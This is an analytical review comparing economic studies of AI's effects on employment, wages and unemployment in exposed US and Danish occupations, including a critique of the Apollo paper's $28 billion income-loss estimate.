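Edlich and Slok's main finding on jobs is that AI has had no detectable effect, but two of the eight employment estimates in their breakdowns are significantly negative. The coefficients are −0.53 for the second pay quartile and −0.32 for service occupations, equivalent to falls of 41% and 27%. Edlich and Slok report these estimates in their tables but don't discuss them in the text.

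Neither result is good evidence that AI is destroying jobs. The service estimate again depends mostly on medical transcriptionists. The confidence interval for the second quartile runs from a fall of 3% to one of 64%, so the size of any fall is very uncertain. Chance is also a possible explanation. If AI had no effect, eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

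Occupations that were shrinking for other reasons may also have affected the second quartile. Desktop publishers, who lay out pages for print, are probably in that quartile. They score 0.46, just below the cutoff for high exposure, and their number fell 39% between 2022 and 2024. BLS counted only 3,350 of them in May 2025, but the regression gives them the same weight as an occupation with two million workers. Loan interviewers and clerks, which score 0.20, lost 29% of their jobs in the same two years, when high interest rates discouraged borrowing.

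These objections apply to the wage estimates too. The 10.7% loss in the lowest quartile probably also depends on a few exposed occupations, and Edlich and Slok looked for wage effects in as many groups as they did for employment effects. If the small size of the groups is a reason to ignore a 41% fall in employment, it is also a reason for some doubt about who lost most in pay. Accepting the significant wage losses at face value means also accepting that jobs disappeared in two of the groups, which would contradict the claim that companies have held down pay instead of cutting staff.

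### Rebuilding the $28 billion

Edlich and Slok calculate the total loss of income with a simple formula, which they add up over the 11 high-exposure occupations:

income loss = wage effect × number of workers × average wage

Dividing $28 billion by 5.8 million workers gives about $4,800 per worker. The Apollo paper's formula has a separate wage effect for each occupation, but the paper includes no such estimates. Applying the same 6.67% to every occupation gives nearly the same total, as the table shows using the federal survey's jobs and pay for May 2025.

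| Occupation | Jobs | Average pay | Total pay | Loss at 6.67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2.60 million | $46,590 | $121 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Sales representatives, wholesale and manufacturing (nontechnical) | 1.24 million | $82,530 | $102 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 0.90 million | $89,490 | $81 billion | $5.4 billion |
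| Financial and investment analysts | 0.36 million | $116,800 | $42 billion | $2.8 billion |
| The other seven | 0.71 million | $82,300 | $59 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Total | 5.81 million | $69,700 | $405 billion | $27.0 billion |

The remaining $1 billion could come from Edlich and Slok's use of CPS headcounts. Their arithmetic is therefore sound, but the accuracy of the total depends on the 6.67% figure.

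Half of the 28 billion dollars comes from customer service representatives and market research analysts, whose real pay rose by 2.6% and 2.1% between 2022 and 2024. AI could still have reduced pay in those occupations, but only if pay would otherwise have risen much more. Weighted by number of workers, real pay in the 11 occupations rose by about 0.8% over those two years. If AI had reduced these workers' pay by 6.5% between 2022 and 2024, their real pay would have risen by nearly 8% without it. The average rise across all 321 occupations was 0.4%, and even registered nurses and cashiers gained only about 3%.

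If pay in the 11 occupations would also have risen 3% without AI, the shortfall in 2024 was about 2%, or $9 billion a year. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the right comparison, and the survey pools old and new responses, which would hide part of a recent loss.

Edlich and Slok call the $28 billion a "conservative lower-bound estimate". They argue that their count of 5.8 million workers leaves out people in related occupations whom AI may also affect, and any growth in employment in the exposed occupations. This is a reasonable argument that the number of affected workers is higher, but total income may still have fallen by less than $28 billion, because AI may have raised pay in some of the related occupations. A lower bound on lost income would also need a cautious figure for the wage effect. Edlich and Slok instead use their central estimate of 6.7%, whose confidence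 interval corresponds to losses of between $13 billion and $43 billion.

Several features of the paper suggest that the true figure is lower. If the 6.7% is the gap between scores of 1 and 0, each occupation's loss should be multiplied by its score, which reduces the total to about $17 billion. Edlich and Slok also find the strongest wage effects in small occupations, but the four largest of the 11 occupations employ 88% of the group's workers. For large occupations, their estimate is either 5.4% or not significant. If everyone in the group lost 5.4%, the total would be about $22 billion.

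The figure could also be higher, because people in occupations just below the cutoff may have lost pay, and many of those occupations are large. General office clerks, for instance, number 2.5 million and score 0.45. The $28 billion is best treated as a rough central estimate that depends on the regression being right, and it could be much too high or much too low.

The 28 billion dollar loss is also at least partly a transfer. If a company pays its programmers less because of AI, the money may go to shareholders, to other employees, or to customers through lower prices. The formula measures only what workers in the 11 occupations lose.

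### How many workers, now and in 2032

Edlich and Slok say they got 3.7% by dividing 5.8 million exposed workers by a workforce of about 145 million, but that division gives 4.0%. They probably used a larger workforce total than the one they describe. Getting 3.7% would take a workforce of about 157 million, which is close to the 155.5 million jobs in the federal wage survey. One of their charts equates 3.7% with 6 million workers, which would imply a workforce of about 162 million. The mistake is small and does not affect the $28 billion figure, which depends on the number of exposed workers, not their share of the workforce.

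The projection for 2032 is more doubtful. Edlich and Slok applied the BLS employment projections for 2022 to 2032 to the same 11 occupations and arrived at 5.9 million workers. They concluded that the affected population would grow even as its wages continued to fall behind. But BLS publishes new projections every year, and by July 2026 this set was several years old. Its base year was 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only one month.

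BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), published four weeks after the paper, covers 2025 to 2035 and is less favorable to the largest exposed occupations. It projects that total employment will grow by 3.5%, but that employment will fall by 4.0% in office and administrative support (752,100 jobs) and by 1.4% in sales. BLS attributes part of both declines to AI. It projects that computer and mathematical occupations will grow by 7.3%.

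Those three groups include seven of the 11 high-exposure occupations: the three computing jobs, customer service representatives, data entry keyers, statistical assistants and sales representatives. Of the other four, market research analysts and financial analysts are in business and financial operations, and medical records specialists and medical transcriptionists are in the two healthcare groups.

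The seven occupations employ 74% of the high-exposure workers. If each grew or shrank at the rate of its group, together they would lose about 100,000 jobs by 2035. The other four would have to grow by nearly 7%, about twice the average for all occupations, to keep the total at 5.8 million.

Group rates are a rough guide to single occupations, and customer service may well do worse than office work in general. According to TechInformed, BLS expects advances in AI and speech processing to let computers handle more customer interactions. BLS also assumes full employment in the final year of its projections and that technology will advance at about the same pace as in the past. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than that.

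## Other studies using occupation statistics and household surveys

The closest academic counterpart to the Apollo paper is a working paper that Azar and colleagues released three weeks later, on August 21, 2026. Both papers use OEWS wages and find that pay fell behind in exposed occupations without a detectable change in employment. Azar and colleagues' method avoids several of the Apollo paper's weaknesses, so their study is a good test of whether the result depends on those weaknesses.

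### Comparing pay within industries

Azar and colleagues follow "cells", each of which is one occupation in one industry, such as accountants in insurance. Their 3,092 cells cover 431 occupations and 37 industries, with data for every year from 2018 to 2025. The industries, which they call knowledge-intensive, are in information, finance, real estate, professional services, company management, and administrative and support services. The sample excludes hospitals, schools, shops, restaurants and factories.

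They reconciled the old and new SOC codes, so no cell has the gaps in early years that affect five of the Apollo paper's 11 high-exposure occupations. They use the theoretical exposure score by Eloundou and colleagues. It comes from task descriptions that predate ChatGPT, so later changes in pay can't have influenced it.

Their regression is:

log(real wage) = cell effect + industry-by-year effect + βₜ × exposure + θₜ × remote work + error

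The wage measure is the median hourly wage. The industry-by-year effect restricts the regression to comparing occupations within the same industry and year. The measure of remote work is the share of an occupation's job advertisements that offered it in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT.

βₜ is a separate estimate for each year, measured against 2022. The table converts it into the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure, which are about 0.6 points apart on the 0-to-1 scale. The 95% confidence intervals follow from the published standard errors.

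| Year | Pay gap | Interval | Employment gap | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +1.0% | −1% to +3% | +9% | −12% to +34% |
| 2019 | +1.0% | −2% to +4% | +14% | −10% to +43% |
| 2020 | −0.2% | −4% to +3% | +13% | −12% to +44% |
| 2021 | −0.3% | −3% to +2% | +15% | −1% to +33% |
| 2022 | 0 | | 0 | |
| 2023 | −2.2% | −5% to +1% | −7% | −16% to +4% |
| 2024 | −6.7% | −10% to −3% | −20% | −43% to +13% |
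| 2025 | −4.9% | −9% to −1% | −5% | −22% to +16% |

The pay gaps before 2022 are close to zero, as expected if pay was moving in parallel. The gap opens after ChatGPT's release and is statistically significant from 2024. The apparent recovery in 2025 is well within the margin of error.

The employment figures are much less informative. The central estimate is an average fall of about 11% over 2023 to 2025, more than twice the average fall in pay, but the interval runs from a 28% fall to a 10% rise. Azar and colleagues write that AI has affected the price of labor before visibly affecting headcount. Their data can't establish that order, for the same reason Edlich and Slok's can't. Employment in exposed cells also seems to have been shrinking relative to other cells before ChatGPT, though only the 2021 figure is even weakly significant.

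### How far the result depends on weighting

The size of the pay gap varies a lot with choices that have little to do with AI. This table shows the average gap for 2023 to 2025 in five versions of the regression, assuming the same range of exposure in each.

| Version | Coefficient (standard error) | Implied pay gap |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | −0.078 (0.016) | −4.6% |
| No remote-work control | −0.094 (0.024) | −5.5% |
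| Balancing weights from a different model | −0.116 (0.059) | −6.8% |
| No balancing weights | −0.021 (0.009) | −1.3% |
| Broader occupation groups | −0.041 (0.015) | −2.4% |

The balancing weights are meant to make exposed and unexposed cells alike in other respects. They give more weight to a cell whose exposure is unusual for its type of work, such as a low-exposure job in a mostly high-exposure office group. This is a reasonable way to avoid comparing programmers with janitors, but it makes the result depend more on unusual jobs. Without these weights, the gap is still negative and significant, but less than a third as large.

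The standard errors may also be too small. Azar and colleagues cluster them by broad industry, although exposure varies by occupation, and the sample contains fewer than 20 broad industries. If something unrelated to AI held back accountants' pay, it would probably do so in every industry that employs accountants.

The post-pandemic rise in low pay is a possible alternative explanation here too. Administrative and support services include janitors, security guards and landscapers, who have little exposure to AI and whose pay probably rose as well. OEWS would have recorded some of that rise late, which would fit a gap that peaks in 2024. The balancing weights should reduce the problem, but Azar and colleagues' second data source provides more convincing evidence against this explanation.

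### What employers pay new hires

Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so an effect of AI should appear sooner in offers to new staff. Azar and colleagues studied these offers with data from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles online résumés, professional profiles and job advertisements. The cells are narrower, each covering one occupation in one firm and one metropolitan area, and there are 1.7 million of them from 2018 to June 2026. The regression compares occupations within the same firm and year, so a company-wide hiring freeze or pay squeeze doesn't affect the comparison.

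Starting pay in cells at the 90th percentile of exposure was about 4% behind pay in cells at the 10th percentile in 2023 and 2024, 8% behind in 2025 and 10.8% behind in the first half of 2026 (confidence interval roughly 6% to 15%). The pandemic can't easily explain why the gap kept widening after the boom in low-wage pay had ended.

Revelio estimates most starting pay from advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and the CPS, using details such as the firm and job title. These estimates could be wrong if its model is slow to pick up changes in pay or its sources cover some occupations badly. The wages stated in job advertisements avoid this problem, and they had fallen 8.7% behind by 2026.

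The losses were largest in junior positions:

| Position | Gap in starting pay, 2026 | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | −7.5% | −12% to −3% |
| Mid-level | −3.2% | −5% to −1% |
| Senior | −1.8% | −5% to +1% |

These differences are more closely tied to rank than to age. Junior workers in every age group lost pay, with the largest estimated loss among those over 40. Among mid-level workers, the loss was concentrated in those under 40.

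All three figures are smaller than the overall gap of 10.8%, which is surprising because an average should lie between its parts. Part of the 10.8% may come from exposed occupations shifting toward hiring at lower ranks, which would reduce average starting pay even if pay at each rank stayed the same. The samples also differ somewhat. Azar and colleagues show that changes in new workers' education, experience, gender and race explain little of the fall, but they don't report the same check for rank.

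The strictest version of the regression compares only people with the same six-digit SOC code. One code can cover several specialties. "Computer occupations, all other", for instance, includes both web administrators and penetration testers, so firms that employ people in the same occupation can still differ in exposure. The coefficient is larger in magnitude, at −0.262 compared with −0.140 in the main version. A national slump in demand for programmers can't explain this result, because it would affect everyone with the same code.

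### Support for the Apollo paper

Azar and colleagues' results support Edlich and Slok's claim that pay fell behind in exposed occupations after 2022. Their study uses a different exposure score and consistent occupation codes, controls for two of the main rival explanations, and finds flat trends beforehand. Their OEWS results are not fully independent evidence, because a flaw in that survey would affect both papers, but their Revelio results are closer to independent.

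Azar and colleagues also tried a measure of observed exposure from the Anthropic Economic Index in the Revelio data. The coefficient was just significant, at −0.041 with a standard error of 0.021. Edlich and Slok's is −0.067 with a standard error of 0.018. The two estimates are compatible if both scores run from 0 to 1 and Edlich and Slok used their score without a cutoff. Azar and colleagues treat their estimate as descriptive, because low or falling pay in an occupation could affect how much people there use AI.

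The main estimates, 4.9% and 6.7%, are similar in size only by coincidence. One is the gap between two percentiles of theoretical exposure in office-heavy industries, measured against 2022. The other is the gap either between 11 occupations and the rest or between Claude scores of 1 and 0, measured against the 2015–2022 average.

The claim that low earners lose most has less support. Junior jobs generally pay less than senior ones, so the pattern by rank is consistent with it. But the losses in starting pay are concentrated in information, finance and professional services. In administrative and support services, which include outsourced call centers, the estimate is slightly positive and not significant. The sample also leaves out hospitals and restaurants, so it can't be used to test the 24.3% loss that Edlich and Slok report for service workers.

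### Raises for individual workers

OEWS data show the average pay in each occupation but don't track individual workers. The CPS interviews many of the same people a year apart, so researchers can measure how their pay changed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026), both economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used about 300,000 of these year-on-year changes in hourly pay. They measured exposure with the Eloundou score and controlled for industry, date, age, gender, education and the number of job openings per unemployed worker in the person's occupation.

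Before 2023, workers with AI exposure one standard deviation higher got annual raises about 0.8 percentage points larger, before adjusting for inflation. From 2023 on, the difference was 0.41 points smaller (standard error 0.20), at just under 0.4.

This can be consistent with the finding that exposed occupations fell behind, because a person's pay can grow faster than the average pay in her occupation. A programmer's pay might rise 5% a year as she gains experience, while average pay for programmers rises only 3% because beginners replace those who retire. Exposed jobs tend to be professional and office jobs with longer career ladders, so larger personal raises are normal in them. The slowdown in raises is therefore more informative than their size. In Azar and colleagues' sample, the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Over that distance, a slowdown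 of 0.41 points lasting three years would add up to about 3%, not far from the OEWS estimates. The confidence interval is wide, from almost nothing to about 6%.

The two studies disagree more clearly about people who change jobs. Azar and colleagues find the largest losses in pay for new positions. Ahn and Carollo find that exposed workers who switched employers did better after 2022, though the estimate is only weakly significant. One possible reason is that workers move less when few employers are hiring, and those who do move have unusually good offers. However, switchers in industries that advertise many jobs requiring AI skills did worse.

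Higher exposure is associated with longer working hours, but after 2022 this difference shrank by 0.14 hours, or about eight minutes, a week per standard deviation of exposure. This change would not show up in OEWS.

### Unemployment and hiring

Ahn and Carollo also divided the labor force by the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up, and compared twelve-month average unemployment at the end of 2022 with that in May 2026.

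| Exposed share of tasks | Examples | Share of labor force | Rise in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | Cashiers, cooks, janitors | 34% | 0.4 points |
| 25% to 50% | Nurses, teachers, truck drivers | 43% | 0.4 points |
| 50% to 75% | Customer service, accountants | 19% | 0.6 points |
| 75% or more | Software developers, bookkeepers | 4% | 1.4 points |

Most of the extra rise in unemployment in the top group came from slower hiring. Unemployed people from these occupations became less likely to find work, while the rate of job loss rose only a little more than in other groups. Moves between employers also fell more in this group, and kept falling in late 2025 when other groups were recovering. In a normal downturn, unemployment rises most among cashiers and cooks, so the reversed pattern suggests a cause specific to exposed jobs. Possible causes include AI and the technology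 slump that followed higher interest rates.

These are raw trends without standard errors, and they depend on how the study treats people who have never worked. The CPS records no previous occupation for them, and the table excludes those whose exposure Ahn and Carollo could not fill in from other interviews. When they assign exposure to everyone, unemployment in the lowest group rises by 0.9 points instead of 0.4, which halves the gap with the top group. They estimate from their full analysis that AI has raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate when the economy is in neither a boom nor a slump, by about 0.2 points, with considerable uncertainty.

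Massenkoff and McCrory had run a similar test in March with their own exposure score. They used CPS data from 2016 on to compare unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% whose jobs score zero. The gap widened slightly after ChatGPT's release, but they could not distinguish the change from zero. They estimate that the test would detect a widening of about one percentage point. It should therefore detect what they call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubles from 3% to 6%, but it could miss a smaller rise.

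In Ahn and Carollo's study, unemployment rose by about 0.7 points on average in the top two groups, which make up 23% of the labor force, and by about 0.4 points in the other 77%. That difference of 0.3 points is well below what Massenkoff and McCrory could detect, so both studies can be right. A rise of 1.4 points among 4% of workers has little effect on the average for a much larger group.

Massenkoff and McCrory did find a sign of weaker hiring among workers aged 22 to 25. The share who started a job in a highly exposed occupation each month fell by 14% on average after ChatGPT's release, compared with 2022, while entry into unexposed occupations held steady at about 2% a month. The result is barely significant, and they found no such fall for workers over 25. According to TechInformed, Anthropic corrected the chart of these figures three days after publication because the labels of the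 two groups were reversed.

Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations stayed flat. That doesn't rule out harm, because a graduate who never gets a first job has no occupation in the Current Population Survey (CPS) and may not count as unemployed. Young people who weren't hired may instead have stayed in their old jobs, found work elsewhere or returned to school. People also make mistakes when reporting job changes in surveys.

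### What Anthropic's economists said later

Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) described the March measure as an early-warning system, and Anthropic has since updated it. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment in the jobs where people use Claude most to automate tasks. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026) reported that McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

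McCrory limited his judgment to twelve months and acknowledged that young people were finding it harder to get jobs exposed to AI, according to 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026). He doubted that AI was the main reason. The labor market had cooled since 2022 more than in any previous period without a recession, and when employers neither hire nor fire much, people looking for a first job suffer most.

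McCrory's evidence doesn't directly contradict the Apollo paper, because it concerns unemployment and the paper's main result concerns pay. At Harvard in September, he said he expected AI to widen inequality between workers because higher-paid and more skilled people were the ones adopting it (The Harvard Crimson, *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI*, 2026). Edlich and Slok also expect wider inequality, but they think AI will cause it by reducing pay at the bottom, while McCrory thinks AI will mostly help people at the top. In McCrory's most extreme scenario, workers' share of national income falls by about 15 percentage points, from 60% (赵, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, 2026).

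McCrory works for a company that sells AI and would benefit if the public believed AI was not destroying jobs. His chief executive has the same interest but has said the opposite, so that interest alone doesn't settle how far to trust either of them. The CPS is public, and Ahn and Carollo's work is a partial outside check.

### A rosier comparison from 2019 to 2024

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) report results that appear to conflict with this. They used OEWS data from 2019 to 2024 to follow 38 of the highest-ranked and 35 of the lowest-ranked occupations on the Copilot-based measure by Tomlinson and colleagues. Employment and pay both grew in the high-ranked group, and the researchers suggest that AI may have complemented workers in many of these jobs rather than displacing them.

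The growth did occur, but the pay comparison with the low group is less encouraging. The split at 2022 below uses the paper's annual growth rates. Pay is not adjusted for inflation.

| | High AI applicability | Low AI applicability |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, 2019–2024 | +4.1% | −1.3% |
| Average pay, 2019–2024 | +21.7% | +25.2% |
| Average pay, 2019–2022 | +13% | +4% |
| Average pay, 2022–2024 | +7% | +21% |

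Over the five years, pay in the high group fell about 3% relative to pay in the low group. Consumer prices rose by nearly 23%, so the high group's real pay fell slightly. The high group was well ahead in 2022, then lost about 11% relative to the low group in two years. At first sight, that drop is stronger evidence of harm than anything in the Apollo paper.

That figure is unreliable. Average pay in the low group rose 13% in 2023 alone, which is hard to believe for a group made up mostly of manual jobs. The group also includes oral surgeons, whose pay rose 52% over the five years, and a few such occupations can distort an average of 35 occupations. The high group has outliers too, such as fashion models, whose pay rose 124%. Broady and colleagues report no standard errors, use no controls, and say their figures don't prove that AI caused any of the changes.

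Three of the Apollo paper's 11 high-exposure occupations are in the high group. Between 2019 and 2024, employment fell 7% in customer service and 40% among statistical assistants, but rose 27% among market research analysts. Pay rose 22% in customer service, 21% for market research analysts and 7% for statistical assistants, so only statistical assistants' pay fell far behind inflation.

### Where the disagreements come from

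Pay in exposed occupations fell behind whether researchers measured exposure by task ratings, Claude use or Copilot use. The choice of measure can matter much more for employment, where Yin and Ogut got opposite signs from two channels of Claude data. For unemployment, the main issue is how many workers a study counts as exposed. Ahn and Carollo find a clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed 4% of the labor force, which a comparison using the most exposed quarter would probably miss.

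The years matter more for pay. In the Chicago figures, the gap is 3% when the comparison starts in 2019 and 11% when it starts in 2022. Edlich and Slok's long "before" period mixes changes from the pandemic with those that followed ChatGPT, whereas Azar and colleagues measure from 2022. Later data also tend to show larger effects, at least for new hires, so a study that stops in 2024 will probably find smaller effects than one that continues into 2026.

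Removing the control for remote work makes little difference, changing Azar and colleagues' OEWS estimate from 4.6% to 5.5%. Removing the balancing weights matters far more, reducing the estimate to 1.3%. Azar and colleagues don't report a version without the industry-by-year effects, so it is unknown how much those matter. The studies therefore disagree over how much pay has fallen mainly because they use different years and weighting, and over unemployment mainly because some define the exposed group more narrowly than others.

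## Evidence from payrolls, official registers and job advertisements

An occupation's average pay can change even if nobody gets a raise or a pay cut. Suppose eight workers earn $60,000 each and two beginners earn $40,000 each, for an average of $56,000. If one beginner leaves and the employer hires no replacement, the average rises to about $57,800. The federal wage survey would show pay rising 3% and employment falling 10%, although the nine remaining workers earn what they did before.

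Researchers can separate the two changes using payroll files and government registers, which track the same people from month to month and record their ages and employers. If researchers also know which employers use AI, they can compare firms that adopted it with firms that didn't, instead of relying on an exposure score for the whole occupation.

### Young workers on ADP payrolls

The evidence that conflicts most sharply with the Apollo paper comes from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used ADP's monthly records on millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 6% in the most exposed group, which includes software developers and customer service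 representatives, while employment of older workers in that group rose 6% to 9%.

Some of this difference could reflect which firms employ young people. If technology companies hired many graduates in 2021 and then cut back everywhere, young programmers would lose jobs even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compared workers within the same firm in the same month. In that comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 16% relative to the least exposed ones. The estimates for other ages were much smaller and not statistically significant.

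They released a revision in August 2026 with data through June, and summarized it in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). The main figure is now 19%, but it comes from a simpler comparison that doesn't adjust for what each firm was doing.

| Comparison | Data up to | Shortfall among workers aged 22–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Within the same firm and month | July 2025 | 13% |
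| Within the same firm and month | Autumn 2025 | 16% |
| No adjustment for firms | July 2025 | 15% |
| No adjustment for firms | June 2026 | 19% |

Readers can reproduce the 19% from two numbers in the summary. Since November 2022, employment of young workers had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups had therefore fallen about 19% relative to the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

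The shortfall comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. In the 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in salary trends by age or exposure, and the revised version again concludes that "adjustment is occurring through employment rather than base compensation." Base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, so employers could have cut those without changing this result.

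### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they can't yet establish how much of the gap AI caused. Google economists blamed interest rates for the gap, according to Fortune (2026). *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a reply by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, showed that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. But their measure of sensitivity covers workers of all ages, so it may miss the effect on beginners if employers react to higher rates mainly by hiring fewer of them.

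In the same note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the fall in young workers' employment becomes significant only in 2024 when the comparison is made within firms. They attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. The 19% figure is measured from November 2022 and isn't adjusted for firms, so it presumably includes some of that earlier decline.

The August revision gives further reasons to doubt the 16% figure. The gap shrinks when the researchers adjust for education, and some of the divergence began before people widely used generative AI. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, mostly because of differences in education, health care and public administration. The estimates within firms still point the same way, but they now depend more on how the researchers set up the regression.

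Still, several results are hard to explain without AI. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. Young workers also lost ground in jobs that depend on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures teach, while experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on skills learned through practice. A language model trained on text should be better at replacing codified knowledge than those skills. These patterns don't prove that AI is the cause, but interest rates alone would not be expected to produce all of them.

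### Can the payroll results and the Apollo paper both be right?

Edlich and Slok's employment result is compatible with a large shortfall among young workers. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of the workers in an exposed occupation. If their number is 19% lower than it would otherwise be and nothing else changes, total employment in the occupation is only about 2% lower. Even if they made up three-tenths of the workforce, the shortfall would be under 6%. Edlich and Slok's confidence interval runs from a 21% fall to an 11% rise, so their regression would almost certainly fail to detect either loss. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) also describes the change in aggregate employment as small, because older workers in exposed occupations show no comparable disruption.

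This could change if the losses spread to older workers. The lab and ADP now publish a monthly dashboard. According to ADP Research, it covers 25,000 employers, 4 million workers and more than 730 occupations. Richardson reported in one update, *Canaries Dashboard*, that employment in AI-exposed occupations contracted in June. One month does not establish a trend, but the dashboard should show one much sooner than the annual federal survey.

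The results on pay are harder to reconcile. Edlich and Slok report a fall in average pay, which a drop in the number of beginners can't explain, because beginners earn less and losing them raises the average. If young workers are a tenth of an occupation and earn 30% less than their colleagues, losing a fifth of them raises average pay by about half a percent. Pay for workers of a given age must therefore have fallen slightly more than Edlich and Slok's estimate implies.

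The size of the conflict depends on what the 6.7% measures. If it is the gap between two large groups of workers, it should be visible in payroll records. But the Apollo paper's figures suggest it is the gap between Anthropic scores of 1 and 0. In that case, two groups whose average scores differ by 0.3 would be only 2% apart, which is easy to miss when comparing salary trends over three and a half years.

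Employers might also have reduced pay only for new hires, as Azar and colleagues found. If four in ten workers in an occupation started there after 2022 and earn 8% less than they would have without AI, the occupation's average pay would fall by about 3%, although no existing worker took a pay cut. This would reconcile the federal survey with the evidence on existing staff, but it doesn't fit well with the ADP data on young workers. Most people aged 22 to 25 started their jobs recently, so lower starting pay should show up in their salaries first, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't find it there. Employers who hire fewer beginners may be choosing better-qualified ones, whose higher pay hides the decline, but this is speculation.

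The evidence therefore weakens Edlich and Slok's explanation more than their estimates. They argue that firms hold down pay instead of cutting jobs, but the payroll data suggest that firms hire fewer young people without holding down base pay. The ADP study is better evidence on jobs because it can separate workers by age and employer. Its evidence on pay is less decisive, since it could miss small differences and its sample doesn't represent the whole country.

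### Danish workers who use chatbots

ADP's records don't include whether workers use AI. Researchers in Denmark can collect this information because the national statistics office can send surveys to people's official digital mailboxes and link the answers to tax and employment registers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used this approach in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* to study 11 highly exposed occupations, including customer support, marketing, software development and teaching. They invited 115,000 workers in late 2024 and received about 25,000 complete responses from 7,000 workplaces. The registers supplied monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024. An earlier version of the paper was titled "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects".

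Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots at work with similar people in the same occupation who didn't. In a simple comparison, users earned about 9% more if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4% more if it didn't, but the registers show that all of this difference existed before ChatGPT's release. Higher earners were more likely to take up chatbots, and their earnings then changed at about the same rate as non-users'.

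The estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages are all close to zero and rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. Users' earnings were already growing slightly faster before November 2022, and the 2% bound depends partly on Humlum and Vestergaard subtracting that trend. Their month-by-month estimates, which leave the trend in, rule out changes larger than 3%.

They find no effect on earnings, even among people who use chatbots daily or say they save more than an hour a day. They also find no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, though those separate estimates are less precise. Rigid pay rules are unlikely to explain this fully, because the results are similar for teachers, whose pay follows central agreements, and for software developers and marketing staff, who negotiate with their employers.

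One difference is that by December 2024, users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other employed Danes. These users are too few to affect the average. The comparison also doesn't show what AI contributed to their raises, because people often change occupation to earn more.

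### What a comparison of users can miss

Humlum and Vestergaard's result doesn't directly contradict the Apollo paper, because the two papers compare different people. Suppose AI made customer support workers easier to replace, and employers responded by giving all of them smaller raises. AI users and non-users would lose equally, so a comparison between them would show no effect. Edlich and Slok claim this kind of occupation-wide effect.

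Humlum and Vestergaard recognize the problem and test for it in several ways. In the most useful test here, their 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark. If pay in those occupations had fallen 6.5% behind with no change in hours, their share of earnings would have dropped to about 19%. So a loss as large as the Apollo paper's headline figure doesn't seem to have occurred in Denmark by the end of 2024. A smaller loss could have, particularly as the group includes teachers, whose centrally set pay would be slow to respond.

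The end date matters too. Azar and colleagues found the largest losses in starting pay in 2025 and 2026, after the Danish data end.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of young people fell in exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States, but that firms encouraging chatbot use were not responsible for the decline. If AI were directly replacing beginners, the decline should have been larger at those firms. Employers that hadn't adopted AI might have held off hiring because they expected to need fewer people, but a general slowdown in office hiring would produce the same pattern.

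### The Danish central bank's different answer

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), economists at Denmark's central bank, reported in September that firms that had adopted AI were hiring fewer people than comparable firms that hadn't. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* links monthly wage records to a different official survey, which asks firms whether they use AI.

| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
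|---|---|---|
| Adopters | Workplaces that encourage chatbot use | Firms that first reported using AI in 2023 |
| Comparison | Workplaces that don't | Firms reporting no AI use, after removing each firm's 2021–2022 trend |
| Data up to | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Employment | No detectable effect | 6% below trend after two years, 11% by late 2025 |
| Pay | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

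The whole decline in the central bank's study comes from firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalent workers. By late 2025, employment at small adopters was about 15% below trend, while employment at large adopters remained on trend. The firms hired less but did not lay off more people. Employment in their AI-exposed occupations was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations, and the decline was steeper among young university graduates.

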